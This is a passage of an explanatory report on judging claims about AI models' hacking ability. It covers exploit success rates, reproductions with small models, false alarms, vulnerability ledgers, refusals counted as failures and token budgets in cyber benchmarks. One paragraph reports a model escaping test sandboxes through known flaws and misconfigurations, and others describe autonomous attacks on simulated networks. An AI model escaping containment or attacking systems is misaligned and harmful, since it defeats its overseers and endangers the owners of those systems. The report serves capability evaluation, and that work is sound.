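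The higher figure is still useful for some purposes, because an attacker with many crashes would also choose the easiest one and, at a success rate of 72.4%, would need few attempts. The model also showed skill by consistently recognising the most promising flaws from many starting points. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who has found an ordinary flaw and wants to know whether the model could exploit it. Even then, Mythos Preview got partial control in four-fifths of trials.

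Removing the two flaws also changed the order of the older models. Counting partial control, Opus 4.6 scored 15.2% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.4% when all the crashes were included. Without the two flaws, Opus 4.6 fell to 7.6% and Sonnet 4.6 rose to 12.0%. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two flaws as promising but not exploit them, and did better once it had to look elsewhere.

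In a later system card, Anthropic reports 245 working exploits in 250 trials for Mythos 5.1, 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The rise from the earlier 181 to 245 could mean that the model exploited the same two flaws more reliably or that it exploited new ones, so readers need the number of distinct flaws as well as the number of exploits.

ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic describes in the same card, addresses this problem by counting an exploit only if it uses the vulnerability assigned to that task, so a model can't keep returning to an easy one. The benchmark has 869 known vulnerabilities, and testers can run each task with standard defences on or off, which would show how much of a score depends on missing defences. In Anthropic's runs, though, the model under test judged whether its own exploit had used the assigned vulnerability.

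### Small models and the showcase flaws

Sceptics have replied that small, cheap models can reproduce Anthropic's best findings. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) says that independent teams reproduced the showcase findings on commodity models "for a fraction of the price". Its main example is that eight out of eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, but it doesn't mention what information those models received.

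The eight-model test, which Newport also cited, comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE. Fort took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the function (a self-contained piece of a program) that contained each one, and asked the models to assess it. The prompts included some background, and the OpenBSD prompt also hinted at the type of error.

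All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, which Fort calls straightforward. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full explanation, another recovered part of it, and one that failed called the code "robust". Fort says the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The models only described how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort didn't have them build or run anything.

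Fort's models started with the answer's location, so this test is easier than Anthropic's in the same way that Fang and colleagues' first test was easier than their second.

### Flagging sound code

A model that calls all code vulnerable will flag every flaw it is shown. After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that one of the eight models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran each model three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. The six models with complete results found the problem in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and it failed a separate test in which harmless code looked dangerous.

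False alarms at that rate would make a search of a whole program almost useless. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A model that flags the flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 667 reports, 666 of them wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that anyone can generate a plausible report cheaply, but responding to it is slow and expensive for the people who maintain the software.

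However, these were again repeated trials, and all 12 false alarms concerned a single repaired function. That function closely resembled a flawed one, and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find a flaw, so their false-alarm rate on ordinary code could be much lower.

### Searching a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much Fort's results depended on isolating the faulty function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five models eight times on each of the two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. No model fully identified either flaw when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs. With only the faulty function, it explained the flaw fully in one run and mostly in the other seven.

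Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over different files. Results also depend on the setup. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 did reproduce the OpenBSD flaw, and that both it and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD one. Both models got only partial results on two other targets. These were leading commercial models, not small ones, and scanning each file cost up to $30.

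AISLE's follow-up experiment is better evidence for small models than Fort's first test. AISLE gave six models the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw and had them check their own findings over several rounds. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the repaired function every time in Fort's test, never did so in this one. This supports AISLE's view that a good harness can make up for a weak model. But AISLE chose the file, and the score counted only reports of that flaw, not other false alarms. The published results don't include the OpenBSD flaw.

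AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Staff and coding assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and several were real bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers had not known about. The whole project cost under $100 in API fees. At half an hour per finding and $100 an hour, reviewing 40 findings would cost $2,000.

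*System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent attempt that had the same problem on a smaller scale. The test ran AISLE's software on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among so many false positives that a person could easily have overlooked it.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the sceptics' strongest one. Small models can recognise the easier of the two flaws, and with a good harness they can find it in a file of ordinary length. They can also find new bugs if someone sorts through the results. No small model in these tests found the OpenBSD flaw without help or wrote a working exploit for either flaw.

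### From test programs to defended networks

An exploit that works on a test machine may fail on another. Carlini and colleagues warn that their Linux exploits would probably break if someone rebuilt the kernel with different settings. An attacker might be able to adapt them, but that takes more work on a machine the attacker may not be able to inspect.

The system card also reports tests on whole networks, which outside partners ran before the release. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small company networks on its own if they had weak security, by which it meant no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses.

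The same partners tested whether the model could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. It was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration errors, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. Because the model was the same throughout, this is unusually direct evidence that the condition of the target changes the result. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, although its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit might have helped.

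Newer models have passed some of those limits, as the Zero Energy results show, but that range had no security team responding either. Better scores on undefended ranges show that the models are becoming more capable, but they don't measure how much a team that detects and shuts out intruders would reduce the models' success.

However, undefended ranges may be more realistic than they sound. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* argues that most real networks are full of flaws, badly configured systems and unread alerts, so models are unlikely to struggle there. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* points out that most organisations don't fall victim to new exploits built by an advanced model. If attackers can get in through old weaknesses, a model that exploits them well is dangerous even if it never finds a zero-day. None of the AI-assisted attacks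 that the NCSC described in November 2026 used a new weakness.

Real campaigns give only a rough idea of the success rate. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. The other attempts may have failed because of up-to-date software, an alert security team or Claude's own mistakes.

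## Checking whether the reported findings are real, serious and new

A headline such as "AI finds 10,000 flaws" may describe either unchecked suspicions or weaknesses that attackers could use today. To judge the number, readers need to know how far the findings have been confirmed.

### Stages of confirmation

| Stage | What establishes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | An agent describes a possible mistake in the code | Whether the mistake exists |
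| Confirmed crash | The agent's input reliably crashes the program | Whether an attacker could gain anything from it |
| Confirmed vulnerability | A qualified person reproduces the flaw and shows that it weakens security | Whether anyone could exploit it in practice |
| Working exploit | The exploit achieves an attacker's goal on a test machine | Whether it would work on a defended system |
| Exploitation in real attacks | Investigators find evidence that someone used the flaw against a victim | How many other attacks went unnoticed |

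Some flaws skip a stage. A login page that accepts any password is a serious vulnerability, but it never crashes.

Crashes are the easiest findings to confirm, because a tool can detect memory errors automatically. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers after testing Opus 4.6 were real. Mistakes in a program's logic usually have no such tool, so a person has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw.

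Far fewer runs end in a takeover than in a crash. In Anthropic's test on roughly 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, a handful at the next two, and ten takeovers. The takeovers are 0.14% of the runs, about 1.6% of the crashes and at most 1% of the roughly 1,000 projects. The rate per run is the right one for estimating costs, but a developer worried about one project would care more about the rate per project. Readers can't work out either rate from a report that mentions only the ten takeovers.

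The choice of stage also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many. But Opus 4.6 had no takeovers, while Mythos Preview had ten. Zero successes in 7,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,300, and ten successes with a rate no lower than about one in 1,500, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

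### The 198-report sample

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic said that if the remaining findings were similar, it would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

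For a random sample of that size, the sampling error would be small:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

If Anthropic had chosen the reports at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 85% and 93%. But it sent the contractors the most severe findings first, and a margin of error doesn't account for that. Suppose contractors would agree with the model on 95% of its most clear-cut findings and 60% of the others. A sample of only clear-cut findings would show about 95% agreement, however large it was.

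Later reviews were less favourable. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is Anthropic's May update on its programme for securing important software. Selected partners use Mythos Preview on their own code, and Anthropic uses it to scan open-source projects. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings from the open-source scans that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. A flaw downgraded to medium no longer matches the model's rating, so exact agreement on severity was at most 69% even among the valid findings, well below the range from the April sample.

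Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them deserved that rating. The claim of "thousands" therefore depended on this estimate, because reviewers had confirmed only 1,094. The estimate assumed that the unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones.

By November, agreement seemed to have recovered. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard of its open-source findings that the outside firms matched Claude's rating exactly for 88.0% of 1,868 findings. However, these are only findings that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers or planned to report, with priority given to the most serious. Leaving out findings that reviewers had downgraded would raise the agreement rate even if the model's judgement hadn't improved. The firms also upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

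Maintainers gave even lower ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model can't see. A real bug may be harmless because no attacker can reach that part of the code. The maintainers' ratings are therefore a better guide to the danger to users, but a lower rating doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the bug.

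### How a hash commitment works

Outsiders could not check most of the April claim because Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem, because the public had to take the company's word.

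As a partial answer, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of 15 documents that describe flaws or contain exploits. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file that matches it.

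The invented firm could use a hash to show that it had an exploit for the invoicing program without helping criminals. It would publish the hash now and the exploit after the program was fixed. Anyone could then hash the exploit file with the same function and check that the result matched the published hash.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file behind a hash could be empty, so readers can't judge the quality of the finding until the company reveals the file. Revealing it proves that the company had the file when it published the hash, but not that a model found the flaw or did so without help. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones, so readers need to know about the commitments that a company abandons.

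### What Anthropic has revealed

Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July 2026, its post still showed all 15 hashes. That doesn't prove Anthropic missed a deadline, because each flaw has its own deadline, counted from the day Anthropic reports it. It is unclear whether the company has revealed any of the documents since. Other flaws could be inspected from the start. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic said maintainers had already patched the examples it named, including a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel.

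Since May, Anthropic has also kept a much larger public ledger of commitments, with 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a hash stays on the ledger even if the company withdraws the finding, which makes it harder to hide wrong guesses. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider therefore needs an old copy of the ledger to prove when a commitment existed. The ledger also uses a longer type of hash than the April post, so readers can't look up that post's 15 hashes there.

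Anthropic has been slow to reveal some of these findings. In June, Garrity counted ten that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without publication (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Outsiders were therefore still waiting to see some of the most serious findings in early December.

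### Patches and rejections

On 2 November, Anthropic gave these totals for its search of open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 1.7% of the candidates, but this figure does not measure the model's accuracy, because most of the drop from candidates to patches is work that people have not yet done. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced. The firms had not yet reviewed 31,590 candidates, and they had rejected only 367 of those they had reviewed. On 22 May, Anthropic's figures, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. The share of reported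 flaws with a patch has since doubled, from 6% to 12%.

The table isn't a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings directly to maintainers without the firms' review. It warns that these may include false positives. The firms' validity rate of 94.2% also counts as valid any real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends maintainers findings without human review. The curl project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Only 24% of the 25 assessed reports described a vulnerability. One project can't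 represent all open-source software, but the result is a reason not to apply the firms' 94.2% to findings they haven't reviewed.

The number of patches is disputed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes, based on ledger entries marked as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 probably includes many patched flaws whose details the ledger still hides. Over the previous two months, VulnCheck found 15 more fixes, while Anthropic's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's total because they can't check it entry by entry, as they can with VulnCheck's.

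VulnCheck's own research also supports the claim that many of the findings are real. VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, compared with the 230 Anthropic reports for its ledger. The published entries include flaws in the Linux kernel and in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption.

The largest total is harder to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed fewer than 38,000 candidates in November, so most of the 129,000 must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the partners' own software, where outsiders can't inspect them.

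### Duplicates and earlier discoveries

A long list of findings may include the same flaw several times. Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a "duplicate" when it turns out to describe the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September, and misread the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger, so the much longer list of unreviewed candidates may contain many repeats too.

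Other people found some of the flaws first. By September, Garrity had identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case Garrity described, AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

A maintainer has little use for a report of a flaw that someone has already repaired. The report may still be good evidence of the model's ability, because someone else's discovery doesn't in itself make the flaw easier to find. The evidence is weaker if the model could have had access to an account of the earlier discovery, or if the code it examined already contained the patch.

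### The ARTEMIS trial

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* improves on most counts of findings by recording invalid submissions as well as valid ones and by comparing agents with professionals on the same network. The researchers, led by a team at Stanford University, used a live university network of about 8,000 machines, so the flaws had arisen in normal use. They tested ten professionals, six existing agents and ARTEMIS, an agent they had built.

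ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its valid submission rate was 82%, which implies that two of its 11 submissions were wrong. With so few submissions, the true rate could be between about 48% and 98%. According to the paper, the agents had higher false-positive rates than the professionals.

The cheaper version of ARTEMIS reportedly cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester, but a client would also have to pay someone to separate valid findings from false ones. ARTEMIS was the best of the seven agents tested, and existing agents such as Codex and CyAgent did worse than most of the professionals. The trial therefore shows what a well-built agent could do in 2025, not what a typical one could.

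### Exploitation in real attacks

Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year and reports evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, one of them in the publishing software Ghost.

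Only two of the 442 flaws (0.45%) are known to have been exploited, but with such small numbers the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, so these flaws may be no less attractive to attackers than others. Many were also recent, and some may still be exploited. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

CyberScoop reported that VulnCheck's review showed that fears of AI-discovered flaws fuelling more attacks were so far unfounded. Garrity, who wrote the review, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026) that the evidence suggested frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. Those conclusions are reasonable for attacks in early 2026, but the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

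Low exploitation rates are not evidence that the models are weak. Attackers do not exploit almost 99% of all published vulnerabilities, including those found by human experts, and nobody concludes that the experts lack skill. Attackers may ignore a flaw because few organisations use the software, most have installed the patch, or an older weakness is easier to exploit. When a defender uses AI to find a flaw and the maintainer fixes it before attackers can use it, a low exploitation rate is the intended result.

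The data also come mainly from people who report what they find. A criminal who uses a model to discover a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret. If investigators later detect the attack, they may be unable to tell that AI found the flaw, which would then be missing from VulnCheck's 1,061.

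## Checking whether a result understates capability

A demonstration report can also make a model look weaker than it is. The invented firm's agent broke into the invoicing program on its fortieth run. If the firm had paid for only 30 runs, it would have reported a failure, and the program's users might have thought they were safe from such agents.

A failed run may mean the model can't do the task. But the testers may also have stopped the run too early, counted a refusal as a failure, given the agent unsuitable tools or set a challenge that nobody could solve.

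### The cost-aware Cybench study

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how much security agents achieve for a given amount of money. They gave each model three runs at each of Cybench's 39 capture-the-flag challenges, normally 117 runs in all. The agents could use a command line and Python, and could submit up to three flags per run. Each run had a budget cap, usually $2.10 in API costs, and counted as a failure if it went over. The agents didn't know about the cap. These were the main results:

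| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Refused runs | API bill | Published cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $42.47 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $48.88 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $40.66 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $94.58 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $30.43 | $1.03 |
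| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $36.63 | $1.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $64.58 | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $1.55 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | $1.64 | none |

The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Flash come from the same runs. The researchers rescored every run that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure, which removed 12 of the model's 101 solves. Because the agent didn't know its budget, a real $0.80 cap would probably have given much the same result.

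The cap affected other models to different degrees. In an earlier set of runs, Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% with the full budget and 55.6% with $0.80, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%. The lower budget therefore widened GPT-5.5's lead from about 20 points to about 36. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a $0.75 cap from the start. Its runs cost $0.57 on average, so many of them probably ended at the cap, and its 43.9% score is poor evidence of what it could do with a larger budget.

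A limit on tool calls would have favoured different models. GPT-5.5 used about 21 calls per run and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 145. Most models had found nearly all their flags within 50 calls, but V4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. A 50-call limit would have greatly lowered V4 Flash's score, even though its calls were cheap.

The study's scores could also include errors that make them too high, since the CTF-ABACUS audit found that agents sometimes get Cybench flags without properly solving the challenges.

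### Recalculating the cost of a solve

The published cost per solve for GPT-5.5 is its $42.47 bill divided by 36.7 solved challenges. The 36.7 is 94.1% of 39, the average number of solves from one run at each challenge. The bill, however, appears to cover all three runs. One run at each challenge could have cost Opus 4.8 at most about 39 × $2.10 = $81.90, but its bill was $94.58. Across all its runs, GPT-5.5 recovered the flag 110 times, so the calculation should be:

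API cost per solve = $42.47 / 110 ≈ $0.39

The other published prices are also about three times too high, so the solves look more expensive than they were. Leaving failed runs out of a report has the opposite effect.

The corrected figure still understates the full cost, because Kassianik and colleagues excluded computing infrastructure, storage and analysts' time, and treated the command line and Python as free.

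As with Huang's coding agent, the average cost per solve doesn't show how much more the harder solves cost. Raising the cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 produced 12 more solves and added $18.45 to the total cost. Those extra solves cost $1.54 each, compared with about $0.34 each for the first 89.

### Refusals scored as failures

Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 runs before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the score to a policy filter and warn against reading it as a lack of ability. In the other half of their study, where agents defended by investigating records of past attacks, Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the available points. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Fable 5 has built-in safety classifiers that its sibling Mythos 5 lacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in most of its trials in Anthropic's Firefox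 test.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved the other 11, so it never failed a challenge it attempted. The same is true of GPT-5.5, whose seven failures were all refusals. Refusals also distort the cost per solve, which is lowest in the table for Sol because a refusal uses hardly any tokens.

Leaving refused runs out of the calculation may overstate capability. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of the 78 runs it didn't refuse, or 98.7%, but it may have refused the harder challenges more often. In a later set of runs, after the status of the researchers' OpenAI account had changed, Terra scored 85.5% and Sol 87.2%. Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. The researchers don't attribute these changes to the account alone, since the date and OpenAI's systems had changed too.

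Whether to count refusals as failures depends on the claim. A score of 0% on these challenges is a fair measure of what a member of the public could do with Fable 5 in July 2026, but a poor measure of what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed or its developer removed them.

An evaluator who looks only at scores can miss that a result understates capability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of nine models from the institute's cyber tests. One model had refused in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting flags. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

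### Performance by token budget

The government institute AISI measured the effect of much larger budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), letting agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

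AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles, so the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens per attempt. If failed runs use their whole budget, the model needs about 40 million tokens per success at the lower limit and between 117 million and 167 million at the higher one. A low limit can therefore understate both how often a model could succeed with more tokens and how many tokens each success would then take.

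A budget cap that is too tight can raise the cost per success if it stops almost every run before it succeeds. AISI and Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests, found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they increased the budget. Beyond some point, most of the additional spending went on runs that had already gone wrong.

Token caps affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures this with a time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

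The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months on tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which makes the doubling time about 38% shorter. AISI had acknowledged in May that its limit understated what models could do. It kept the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

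A larger budget won't necessarily turn every failure into a success. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on tasks outside security with up to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but by less and less. In the defensive half of the study by Kassianik and colleagues, doubling the cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI believes that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. Someone who blames a low score on the budget should be able to show that performance was still rising at the limit or that many failed runs had reached it.

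### Weak harnesses and broken tests

The harness can limit a model's performance however much the testers spend. In AISI's review, three of the nine models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. They wrote long summaries or asked for help instead, and the harness kept prompting them to continue. AISI thought different prompts might have helped. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases from other fields, in which supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

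An agent can also fail before it reaches the part of the task the testers wanted to measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that Mythos Preview failed the institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the office network that came first. This failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this kind of explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at remembering a piece of information and using it later, but in many failed runs it had never found the information. When given a hint that helped it tell two kinds of network service apart, it found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when given an irrelevant message of the same length. The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer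 Gemini 3.7 Flash, so an explanation for one model's low score may be wrong for its successor.

Some tests contain tasks that no agent could complete. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excluded nine faulty challenges from InterCode-CTF, most of which relied on servers that no longer worked. Lee and colleagues found missing files and dead links in another benchmark, NYU CTF Bench. If nine of a test's 100 challenges are impossible, a perfect agent will score 91%. Scoring software can be wrong too. Until April 2026, a bug in one public version of CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, made it test the wrong input. Inspect Evals' public version of *Cybench* lets testers run the known solutions first to confirm that the challenges work.

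### How the same omission can mislead either way

A reader who doesn't know the test conditions can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down:

| Undisclosed condition | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The testers spent more than a real attacker would | The cap stopped runs that were still making progress |
| Safeguards | The testers switched them off, but the public version has them | The model refused tasks it could have done |
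| Harness | Its builders designed it around the target | It lacked a tool the model needed |
| Attempts | One success in many runs counted as a pass | The model had only one try |
| Faults in the test | A file exposed the flag | A file needed for the solution was missing |

Readers therefore shouldn't assume that missing details always make a model look more capable than it is. A security firm advertising its agent has a reason to choose conditions that raise the score, while a developer that wants to release a model without restrictions would benefit from a low one. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks evaluators to document their safeguards, settings and scoring methods, whatever the result.

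### Peak and typical results

Even with full disclosure, a reader needs to know whether a number describes the model's best run or its usual one. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and 22 steps on average. The model could therefore carry out the whole attack, but in most attempts it didn't.

Comparing one model's peak with another's average can hide a large improvement. In an earlier AISI study of seven models on the same simulated network, the best single run completed 22 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so a report that gave "22 steps" for both would make the earlier model look as capable as Mythos Preview.

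The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 66% with three attempts and 97% with ten, so a tester who stopped after three could easily have missed the ability.

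AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* treats best-case performance and expected real-world use as separate objectives. Which measure is more useful for an attacker depends on whether they can try again after a failure. Someone who has a copy of the target software can try ten times in private and needs only one working exploit. An intruder in a monitored network may lose access after the first mistake, so the success rate on a single attempt matters more.

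## Writing a fair report, with a worked example

Demonstration reports nearly always include the successes, but they are much less likely to include the number of failed runs, the total cost or the amount of human help.

### Current reporting practice

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on 18 prototype hacking agents. Every team reported success rates. About half reported token counts or costs, and half gave the step or time limit for a run. Four teams didn't give the number of runs per model, and the rest averaged 4.6. With so few runs, a test can easily miss something an agent can do only some of the time.

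Most of the missing numbers would have been easy to collect. All the teams had examined their agents' errors, so they had records of failed attempts, and any team that paid for a model would have had a bill showing the cost.

Newer papers don't seem to do much better. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 32% measured cost, tokens or running time, 18% checked whether results were consistent, for example across repeated runs, and 12% compared the agent with people. Only 5% measured whether the agent stayed within its authorised limits. These shares don't prove that reporting has got worse since the earlier review, because many of the 100 papers concern agents that repair software or watch for intruders.

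Reports on single cases have similar gaps. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed tests in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task, such as running a shop or writing a large program. Almost every test lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or cost reported alongside capability. Few of these tests involved hacking, but a report on one exploit has the same structure and needs the same information.

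The best hacking reports of 2026 are more open than the average paper, but they still leave out details. Anthropic disclosed the cost of its whole OpenBSD search but not its contractors' fees, and Calif published its prompts but didn't name the Claude model.

### Published checklists

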